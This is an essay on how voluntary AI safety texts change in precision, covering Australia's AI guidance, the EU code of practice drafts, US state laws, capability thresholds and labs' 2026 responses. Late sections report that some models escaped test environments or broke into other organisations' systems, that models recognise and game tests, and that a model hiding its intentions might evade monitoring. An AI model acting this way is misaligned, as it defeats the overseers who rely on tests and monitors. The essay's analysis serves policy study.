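In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which had ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI. Thirteen months later, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) replaced the whole standard with six practices, from "Decide who is accountable" to "Maintain human control". The guidance has a short version for organisations starting to use AI and a long version for governance professionals and technical experts.

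In *Supporting safer AI adoption*, the department said it made the change because industry wanted "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". The National AI Centre says the revision condensed the guardrails and removed redundant language, and that the long version includes all the practices of the 2024 standard and extends them to developers. The law firm Allens, in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), also found that the update added detailed steps for putting the advice into effect.

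On this evidence, going from ten headings to six did not make the guidance as a whole less precise. Even the short version includes definite instructions to appoint a senior leader to oversee the organisation's use of AI, write an AI policy and keep a register of all its AI systems. An outsider with access to the organisation could check in a few minutes whether it had followed each one.

Other instructions leave more to judgement. People should exercise "meaningful" oversight, and buyers should ask for proof that a supplier has "properly tested" a system. For uses that need additional attention, an organisation need only "consider" having a third party test the system. None of these instructions sets a level of performance or risk at which an organisation must stop using a system.

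The short version contains 30 numbered actions, 13 for "getting started" and 17 as "next steps". The next steps include making a specific person accountable for each AI system and assessing the risks of each use. The National AI Centre tells readers that they do not need to implement everything at once and can adapt the practices to their circumstances. A small business could therefore follow this advice in good faith for some time without doing a full risk assessment.

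This may still be an improvement if the business would otherwise have done nothing. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about the ethical performance of AI, but only 29 per cent had been able to implement responsible practices. If the 2024 standard was too long for many of its readers, a shorter text could produce more good practice even though it initially asks for less. The survey measured responsible practices in general, not use of the standard, so it shows a need for practical help but not that the ten guardrails had failed. It also predates the change. A later survey would have to show a rise above 29 per cent to suggest that the shorter text had helped, and even then the rapid spread of AI in business might explain the rise.

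The pressure on businesses to follow the guidance may have weakened at the same time. According to CEDA, an Australian policy organisation, the 2024 standard was largely meant to prepare businesses for possible mandatory guardrails. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case found it somewhat surprising that the government had replaced the standard so soon, and thought this raised questions about the future of the mandatory guardrails. A business that expects a rule to become law has a reason to study ten detailed guardrails. If businesses don't expect a law, the guidance has to be convenient enough that they choose to follow it, which might partly explain why the new version is so much easier to start on.

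### Whether optional guidance can become ordinary practice

The main weakness of all this guidance is that it is as optional as the text it explains. Business groups prefer optional guidance. Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, supports the Hiroshima questionnaire as a format for sharing what companies do "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". When guidance explains a text precisely, signatories may stay simply because they can ignore the guidance.

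Suppose ten companies have promised to test their models "appropriately", and six are willing to pay for outside testing while four are not. If the drafters amend the promise to require outside testing, the four leave and the six comply. If the drafters instead publish guidance recommending it, all ten stay and the same six comply. The guidance keeps more members but produces no more testing, and the four keep whatever credit comes from having signed.

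Over time, the six members that follow the guidance might stop paying for outside testers when they notice that nothing happens to the other four. Or some of the four might start following it, because they are still members and people keep asking why they haven't. Guidance is worth more than an amendment only if the second effect is stronger, so it matters a good deal whether buyers, auditors and courts start to treat the guidance as ordinary practice.

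Some companies told Ema and colleagues that they wrote their reports for business clients, and they expected those clients to use the reports when choosing and assessing suppliers. Australia's guidance similarly tells buyers to ask suppliers for proof of testing. But sellers' expectations and government advice don't show what buyers do. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues were still recommending that governments and large customers consider giving weight to Hiroshima reports in procurement, which suggests that few did. Private security companies had a much stronger reason to join their association, because the UN would not hire armed guards from companies outside it.

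Auditors have even less to work with. Ema and colleagues suggested leaving audits to schemes separate from the Hiroshima questionnaire, partly to avoid discouraging companies from reporting. Bogen and colleagues wanted reports to identify any parts checked by an independent auditor, who the auditor was, and what they found. Auditors working under the White House accord of 2026 will need some idea of what adequate controls look like, and existing guidance is an obvious source. The companies that hire them will largely determine whether they use it.

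Courts could have the greatest effect. In a negligence case, a judge generally has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice is relevant but not decisive. A company that had ignored widely used guidance might struggle to explain why. The National AI Centre notes that negligence law may apply to an insecure AI system if poor risk management amounts to a failure to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and that company directors also have duties of care. A court would still have to decide that the guidance fairly described reasonable care, and there is no clear example yet of one doing so in a case against an AI developer.

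If courts or large customers began to rely on guidance, companies would have more reason to follow it and more reason to fight over its wording. Some might stop publishing detailed answers that a claimant could later quote against them. When the EU's disinformation code was about to gain legal weight, the large platforms dropped almost a third of what they had signed up to, although the wording had barely changed. Most AI guidance has not yet been tested in this way, so its good record of keeping supporters comes from a period when they could ignore it with little consequence.

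## When law attaches to voluntary texts

Legislatures have begun to give legal effect to some voluntary texts. In the EU, a company can follow a voluntary code to show that it complies with a statute. California can fine a large developer for breaking a framework the developer wrote itself, and Texas gives a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised standard. These arrangements give companies different reasons to prefer exact or vague wording.

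### Outside evaluation in the EU code

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models four extra duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that the act describes these duties broadly and gives no details on how to comply. The EU created the code of practice to supply those details. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The chairs explained many of their changes, so the record of who wanted what is unusually good.

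| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Required if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | Required unless a similar model is considered safe or no suitable experts are available |
| Risk thresholds | Tiers of severity, including an "intolerable" one | An unacceptable tier for each risk, with reasons | "Measurable" tiers that each company defines |
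| Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay", with a list of what to report | Within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The commitment had no exceptions, but it did not define "sufficient" or specify who counted as an expert. The chairs asked readers to help settle who counted, since outside evaluation was still an immature industry.

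The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was much more exact. A company would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The assessors would have to know the field, have the technical skills, keep information secure and be sufficiently independent of the company. A company that searched in good faith but found nobody suitable could assess the risk itself and explain why.

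Suppose a company with a strong safety team develops a model that closely resembles a competitor's existing one. The November wording would have required some outside testing, although it did not specify how much. The December wording was more precise for every signatory, but it would have let this company release the model without any outside testing.

The chairs explained that developers worried about the shortage of evaluators, thought the requirement might be unnecessary and onerous, and feared it would in effect become official approval. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing before every release. Both groups asked for more detail about which assessors would be acceptable. The developers therefore objected to how strict the measure was and to the authority it gave outsiders, but they wanted part of it to be more precise.

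The chairs also tried to ease the fear that companies would need official approval to release a model. Companies would not have to submit the assessors' results until they released the model, and could reject the assessors' advice if they recorded their disagreement.

Outside evaluation stayed in the later drafts. techUK (2025), a British trade association, found that the third draft still called for independent experts to evaluate the most advanced models. According to CSIS, the final text requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find adequate experts. Industry complained that even this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models is open to interpretation, and a company in a hurry to release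 a model would have a strong reason to claim it.

### Thresholds, targets and deadlines

Risk thresholds also became somewhat more exact. In November the chairs wanted companies to sort sources of risk into severity tiers, and asked what those tiers should be. In December they wanted each company to justify the level of risk it considered unacceptable and, where possible, to define its tiers on a scale that allowed comparison between signatories. The final text requires measurable tiers but lets each company choose them. Two companies could therefore measure the same risk equally well but consider very different levels of it unacceptable.

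The December draft also included dozens of key performance indicators, many with numerical targets. One target was for companies to define an unacceptable tier for 100 per cent of the risks they identified. This was precise but easy to meet, because a company could set every tier so high that no model would reach it. Other targets would have taken more work. For example, half the evaluations a company used as evidence for the highest risk tier had to have been reproduced.

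The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the indicators. It also cut the safety and security section from 19 commitments to 16, the number given in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, had complained of ambiguous language in the second draft. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft weakened transparency overall, which worried smaller organisations.

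Removing the indicators clearly made the code less precise. It probably affected strictness less, since the chairs had called the indicators preliminary and several only checked whether a company had written something down.

The incident reporting commitment, by contrast, became more precise. The December draft committed companies to reporting serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase taken from the act. Respondents supported the commitment but asked what counted as a serious incident and how to report one. The final code, as CSIS describes it, gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

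These deadlines are far more exact than anything in the code about acceptable risk. They are some evidence that companies will accept precise wording for a duty they cannot avoid, especially if the wording makes clear what is enough to comply. They are weaker evidence about purely voluntary promises, because the act would have required companies to report incidents even without the code.

### Who signed

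Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. These are complaints about clarity and strictness, so they do not show that precise wording drove Meta away.

xAI's decision to sign only the safety and security chapter is a little surprising if exact safety commitments are what companies most dislike, since this chapter contains the outside evaluations and the reporting deadlines.

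The list of signatories has since shrunk. An earlier version of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. By September 2026 the page listed 21, plus xAI. The Commission had removed eight lesser-known companies, including Accexible and Lawise, and added AI Studio Delta. The page doesn't explain the changes, so the eight may have withdrawn or the Commission may have corrected its list.

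All the large developers on the earlier list were still there after the total fell from 28 to 21, so the fall is less serious than it looks. The total is also a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A small company that signs the code to show that it respects copyright may never have a model that needs an outside evaluation.

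### What signing gains a company

The European Commission promises signatories of the EU code of practice a lower administrative burden and more legal certainty than it promises companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing does not guarantee that a company is complying with the law. The code's first two drafts stated that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

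The benefits became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. These powers apply to Meta as well as to the signatories, so refusing the code did not free Meta from the underlying duties. The September list shows that the large signatories stayed for at least the first weeks of enforcement, but a company has little reason to leave when the law still applies to it.

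The pressure became a diplomatic issue when, according to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that this is an exaggeration, but companies' willingness to sign a voluntary code that makes it easier to comply with a law is weak evidence of what they would accept freely.

The Commission can also make the rules more precise without asking for new signatures. It has published guidelines on the act's key concepts, and the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to apply the code consistently. An AI developer would find it harder to dismiss the AI Office's interpretation than banks found it to dismiss the Race to Zero campaign's, because the office can request access to the developer's models. The arrangement resembles Guzman and Meyer's "international common law". It could also loosen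 the code if the companies on the taskforce persuade the AI Office to accept lenient interpretations.

### What survived in state laws

In the United States, California has gone furthest in making companies' own safety frameworks enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an ambitious bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow the framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish their safety policies. Illinois approved a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026.

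According to CSIS, California lawmakers added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the governor signed the bill in September. New York lawmakers dropped the same kind of requirement from their original bill after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluation.

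Provisions that were more exact survived in all three states. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents in California and Illinois, and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. In New York, they have 72 hours. The three laws also define catastrophic harm with thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. As with the EU code, outside evaluation met much more resistance than specific numbers did.

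CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call such laws shallow because they do little to change behaviour. But even a shallow law could stop a company from quietly abandoning its current practice, as several companies have done with their voluntary frameworks.

These laws also reach few companies. SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and New York adopted the same criteria. CSIS counted only three such models in May 2026, from OpenAI and xAI, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That count is probably too low, because developers often do not disclose how much computing power they used. A developer that meets the criteria must have a framework,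 so the important choice it still has is what to put in it.

### Liability for a company's own wording

If a state can fine a company for violating its own safety framework, the company has a reason to write one that is hard to violate. Suppose one company promises to finish its safety tests thirty days before a release, and another promises to test "in good time". If both finish twenty days before release, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

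The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. If a framework makes 40 exact promises, each with a 5 per cent chance of a provable breach in a given year, the company should expect two breaches a year (40 × 0.05) and up to $2 million in fines. Rewriting the promises vaguely enough to cut the chance to 1 per cent would lower the expected number of breaches to 0.4 and the maximum expected fine to $400,000. The company would save at most $1.6 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the California law covers, which seems too little to determine how a frontier developer writes its safety policy. Bad publicity from an official finding that it broke its own rules might matter more.

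Liability could also discourage a company from looking for problems. The first draft of the EU code would have required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for internal decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into severe risks before it began. The chairs removed the requirement and asked companies only to explain the reasoning behind their decisions.

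Lawmakers can limit the incentive to be vague in two ways. The first is to require a framework to cover certain subjects, so that a company can't avoid liability by saying nothing. This doesn't set a required level of safety, however. SB 53 makes developers disclose how far they use national and international standards, and a company might comply by writing that it considers relevant standards where appropriate. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to use the second way, which is to write some of the exact requirements themselves, as they did with the deadlines for reporting incidents.

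Their other option is an audit, but its effect depends on what the auditor has to judge. The European Commission's December draft distinguished between adherence, meaning whether a company had followed its framework, and adequacy, which included whether the framework was detailed enough for anyone to evaluate its effectiveness. Auditing adherence alone gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is easier to show that they kept a vague promise, whereas an audit of adequacy could fail a framework for being vague. The draft allowed a company's own staff to carry out both assessments, so an independent judgement of adequacy would need a stronger rule. Illinois's audits will discourage vague wording only if the auditors can criticise the text as well as the company's conduct.

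Revisions to company frameworks give this theory mixed support. xAI and OpenAI had loosened parts of their frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. They may have expected a law, but California could not yet fine them for violating their own frameworks.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite came after the law and weakened its commitments, as one would expect from a company worried about liability. But Anthropic attributed the change mainly to competition, and in the following months it made its threshold for AI research more exact, which a company mainly trying to avoid definite statements would be unlikely to do.

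A better test would compare companies above and below California's revenue limit before and after the law. If only those above the limit replaced "will" with "may", liability would be a likely cause. The evidence would still be weak because there are so few developers, and particularly because the largest companies also face the most commercial pressure.

### Rewards for following a standard

Some states use voluntary standards to reward companies or judge their conduct. Many laws and bills refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares five states.

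| State | How the law uses voluntary standards |
|---|---|
| Colorado, original act | Organisations that use AI must base their risk programme on a recognised framework, and following one also gives them a defence |
| Texas | Following a recognised framework gives developers and users a defence |
| California | Large developers disclose whether and how far they follow standards |
| New York | Developers disclose how they "handle" standards |
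| Montana | Organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure must consider standards in their risk management |

The Texas defence is an affirmative defence, so the company has to prove it. This could encourage detail, because a company that may need to show a court that it followed the NIST framework has a reason to keep dated test results and record who approved each decision. California's fines could have the opposite effect, since a company there can reduce its risk by promising less.

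The reward probably encourages adoption more than it improves safety. The NIST framework sets no limit on how much risk a company may accept, so even a reckless company might be able to claim the defence. Support for such rewards is also unsettled. A state working group removed the references to outside standards in its proposed revisions to Colorado's act.

Pending bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would require more in return. They would protect developers from certain product liability lawsuits if the developers tested their systems according to industry best practice and sent the state attorney general a data sheet that included red-teaming results. Few companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments published such results when they had nothing to gain. Protection from lawsuits is a much better reason to disclose them, although sending results to an attorney general is not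 the same as publishing them.

Citing an outside standard also saves lawmakers from writing technical details that would soon need changing. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards bodies have more expertise than legislatures and can respond faster to new technology. They acknowledge that such standards are nonbinding and vulnerable to capture by industry. Offering legal protection for compliance partly makes up for the lack of obligation, but it also gives companies more reason to try to influence the standards. If they persuade a standards body to relax a test, they may keep their protection while doing less to earn it. Most of the bills that Fryc examined do not specify who decides which standards qualify, though a New York bill lets the attorney general designate them.

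Fryc believes courts are already turning the NIST framework and ISO 42001 into legal requirements in practice, without a statute. But the decisions he cites on the standard of care concern a school district and a cruise line, so the evidence about AI is weaker than his claim suggests.

Following a standard suggests good faith, so it can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. But courts have made exceptions, including when a company met industry standards, knew that a danger remained, and neither warned people nor fixed it. An AI developer whose own tests had revealed a serious danger could face the same argument, even if it had carefully followed the NIST framework.

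## How fast capability growth affects precise commitments

A capability threshold is less durable than a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, which means the same thing however capable the model is. A company writes the threshold with current models in mind, and a better model may reach it, or make the test for it useless, before the company next revises its policy.

### How long thresholds and tests have lasted

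Seven thresholds and tests have reasonably clear dates for when they began and when a model reached them or their authors replaced them.

| Threshold or test | Began | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task suite, version 1.1 | January 2026 | A model reached its ceiling in May 2026 | 3 months |
| xAI's draft cyberattack thresholds | February 2025 | Grok 4 exceeded them in July 2025 | 5 months |
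| 10²⁶ training calculations, California's SB 53 | September 2025 | CSIS counted three models above it in May 2026 | 8 months at most |
| OpenAI's "High" cyber level | April 2025 | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 | 10 months |
| Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research | March 2025 | Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 | 11 months |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | April 2025 | OpenAI placed its model Astra at this level in September 2026 | 16 months |
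| Anthropic's third safety level | September 2023 | Anthropic applied it as a precaution in May 2025 | 20 months |

METR uses a suite of tasks to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

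The two OpenAI rows start with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the current definitions. OpenAI (2023) published an earlier version on 18 December that already used the same level names. Counting from that date, High lasted about 26 months and Critical about 32.

The table probably understates how long thresholds last because it omits those no model has reached. For example, OpenAI does not appear to have reported any model at its Critical level for biological weapons. A threshold can also remain useful after a model reaches it. The High level still determined which safeguards OpenAI should apply after February 2026, whereas METR's suite can no longer distinguish well between the strongest models.

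The legal limit of 10²⁶ training calculations has a different problem, which is that it may become a less reliable measure of danger over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. The limit doesn't count that computing power, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing it.

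Drafters could make a threshold last longer by setting it at a higher level of ability, but the danger would soon become hard to define and test for. Suppose ability on some scale doubles every four months, and a company sets a threshold at eight times the ability of its current model. The threshold will last a year. To last two years, it would have to be set at 64 times the current ability, and the company would have little idea what dangers to specify or how to test for them because nobody has seen a model that capable.

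The alternative is to revise more often. OpenAI took 16 months to replace the first version of its framework, and Anthropic's two main rewrites came after 13 and 16 months. Five of the seven thresholds and tests in the table lasted less than 13 months. Anthropic also makes smaller changes, and has published nine versions in 34 months, or about one every four months. That is fast enough to keep up with most thresholds. But outsiders then have to check every new version for weaker promises, and a detailed test may go out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the effort of writing it.

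### Why tests fail before thresholds do

A test stops being informative when models can do its hardest tasks, which may happen well before they reach the threshold. Suppose a threshold is at 80 on some scale of ability, but the hardest task in the test is at 60. A model at 65 and a model at 85 will both get full marks, so the company can't tell which of them is above 80. It could write harder tasks, but these take longer to build and check, and few experts can write them.

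OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on one such test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, which could have inflated its score. The company replaced the benchmark with an internal one made from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The replacement probably won't stay useful for long either, since later models may train on texts that discuss those flaws.

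Even when a model fails a test, the result may not show that its success rate is below a set limit. Suppose a company wants to show that its model succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at a dangerous task. If the model fails all 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The company would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. Running that many attempts is practical for a short automated test, but not for a trial in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory.

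A model may also be capable of more than it shows in tests. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users may later find better prompts or tools. According to Bengio and colleagues, models also recognise tests and increasingly exploit loopholes in them. For all these reasons, showing that a model is below a threshold usually becomes hard some time before anyone can show that it is above it.

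### Deciding under "cannot rule out"

A company in this position needs a rule for unclear evidence. It can add safeguards only once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can take the precautionary option and add them unless tests show that the model hasn't. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, which is increasingly the norm.

Anthropic used the precautionary rule in May 2025, when it applied its third safety level to a new model without having established that the model needed it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

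OpenAI's decision on Astra is the best publicly documented. After a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the decision on 7 August, the day after the company made it. OpenAI tightened its security controls, monitored Astra for risky actions wherever it could act as an agent, and paused internal work that used the model but did not yet meet the new requirements.

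Over the next 25 days, OpenAI gathered more evidence, including an assessment in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack on the computer running it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The precautionary rule brought in stricter controls more than three weeks earlier than a rule requiring proof would have.

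"Cannot rule out" still leaves the company considerable discretion, including over how sure it must be. Suppose two companies each estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If one considers a threshold ruled out when the chance is below 5 per cent and the other when it is below 20, only the first adds safeguards, although they have the same evidence and could publish the same policy. OpenAI's framework bases the decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It also lets the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decide when to order deeper tests of a model that may be near the Critical level.

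The consequences can be just as open to interpretation. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August OpenAI stopped many activities involving Astra, but some training and evaluation continued under the new requirements. This may have complied with the rule, because OpenAI had not yet designated the model Critical and was already defining stricter controls. But OpenAI also sets the standard for ending a halt, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it complied.

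The precautionary rule has its own weakness. Once no test can rule out a risk level, every later model triggers it. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk. From then on, High was in effect a minimum standard for the company's new models and no longer distinguished the more dangerous ones from the rest. This is acceptable if the safeguards are affordable, but if they are expensive, the company has a reason to raise the threshold or demand less certainty before ruling the level out.

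### Three ways to keep a text usable

Drafters can define the dangerous outcome without specifying how to test for it, as OpenAI does for its Critical cyber level. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. When ExploitBench stopped being useful, OpenAI could switch to a new benchmark and expert assessments without changing that definition. Google DeepMind gained a similar advantage by replacing two numerical cyber benchmarks with a shared definition, but this made its threshold less precise.

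One objection is that the company chooses the test. "Many" and "well-protected" have no agreed meaning, and a company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could select harder targets. The outcome itself can also be badly chosen. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber level vague and noted that it depends on "automating" attacks, although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. The commentary also said the Critical level sounded extremely high, yet a model reached it within a year and a half, so even close observers can misjudge how soon an outcome will arrive.

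A text can instead be precise about procedure, specifying who decides, by when, and what happens if they can't agree. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule, which the company adopted in August 2026 for monitoring its models during training and evaluation. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

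This repeats the precautionary rule with a deadline and named teams. It doesn't mention any benchmark, so it could remain in force through several generations of models. The monitoring it requires also takes extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work itself uses.

But a company can follow a procedure perfectly and still miss the danger. The 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system detects something, so a model that hides its intentions may never trigger them. Members of Responsible Care could likewise adopt every listed practice without reducing their pollution much. Fixed periods can also become outdated. A two-week wait before a company uses a new model for research may give testers ample time today, but far too little for a later model that plans over months.

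The third option is to set the threshold relative to other developers. The July 2023 White House commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's best, a definition that needs no updating because it moves with the industry. A related provision in OpenAI's framework directs the Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

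A relative threshold can't stop the whole industry from becoming more dangerous. Suppose companies must run extra tests on any model at least 10 per cent more capable than the best one already released. If each new model is 9 per cent more capable than the last, none will need the tests. After nine releases, the best model will be more than twice as capable as the original one (1.09⁹ ≈ 2.17).

A fixed limit that applies to every developer would avoid this, but it needs a shared measure of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed such limits. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. OpenAI prefers to start with perplexity, combined with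 other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better prediction.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into pieces. A model that treats each word as one piece might have a perplexity of 16. Another that splits every word in two and predicts the text equally well overall would have a perplexity of 4 (4 × 4 = 16). Researchers can correct for this difference, but companies would also need to agree on the test text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. The proposal is a plausible way to begin setting common limits, but perplexity alone would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company may proceed.

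### Tighter practice after the 2026 incidents

Fast progress does not always loosen commitments. In 2026, models from several developers escaped their test environments or broke into other organisations' systems, and some companies responded by becoming stricter.

OpenAI's safety rules changed considerably. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, but in August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to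 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

It is less clear what happened to the framework itself. Axios published *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) on 18 August. In its own, milder announcement that day, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together. It said the changes were not solely a response to its models' attack on Hugging Face, as Free Press Journal reported, and that models were approaching or crossing thresholds first written largely in 2023.

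No new version appears to have followed by early December 2026. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes that document as a guide to how models should behave, not to when the company should hold them back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act, is also a separate document.

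The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. If the third version had taken as long as the second, it would have appeared on 12 August 2026, five days after OpenAI first said that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company designated the model Critical and released it on 3 September. It apparently did so under the old text. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because it had only said that it expected to make the update. But the framework lacked detailed Critical standards when the company first needed them, and its staff had to work them out in a few weeks.

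OpenAI described many of those standards in public, and some were more exact than anything in the framework. But a blog post is a weaker commitment than a policy with numbered versions, because OpenAI could drop the 30-minute rule next year without having to list the change in a changelog. Some of the new wording is also loose. The November post says decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

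Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not becoming stricter in every area. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, the August and November measures were a real sacrifice, since the company delayed both training and releases.

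### Anthropic's pause in releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would slow down too. The coverage can be confusing because Anthropic had both paused a release, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and delayed training, which Lotz (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

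Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January. The training delay gave the company about six more weeks to improve security and move staff to safety work. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees.

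Amodei presented the training delay as a proactive step and said no specific safety risk had caused it. Entrepreneur reports that Anthropic postponed some launches when its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse, so the release decisions seem to have had a more immediate reason.

Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors, and it does not appear to have invoked either. By pausing, it therefore did more than the policy required, nine months after critics had accused it of giving up its promise to pause. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' worry, that a company with a weaker written commitment will behave worse. But it doesn't make the policy a better guarantee, because someone who read the policy in July could not have predicted the pause, and nothing in it obliges Anthropic to pause again.

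The pause is only partly precise. The training delay has a start date in January, but Scripps News gives no date or condition for resuming general releases. Amodei (2026) wants to slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. He describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

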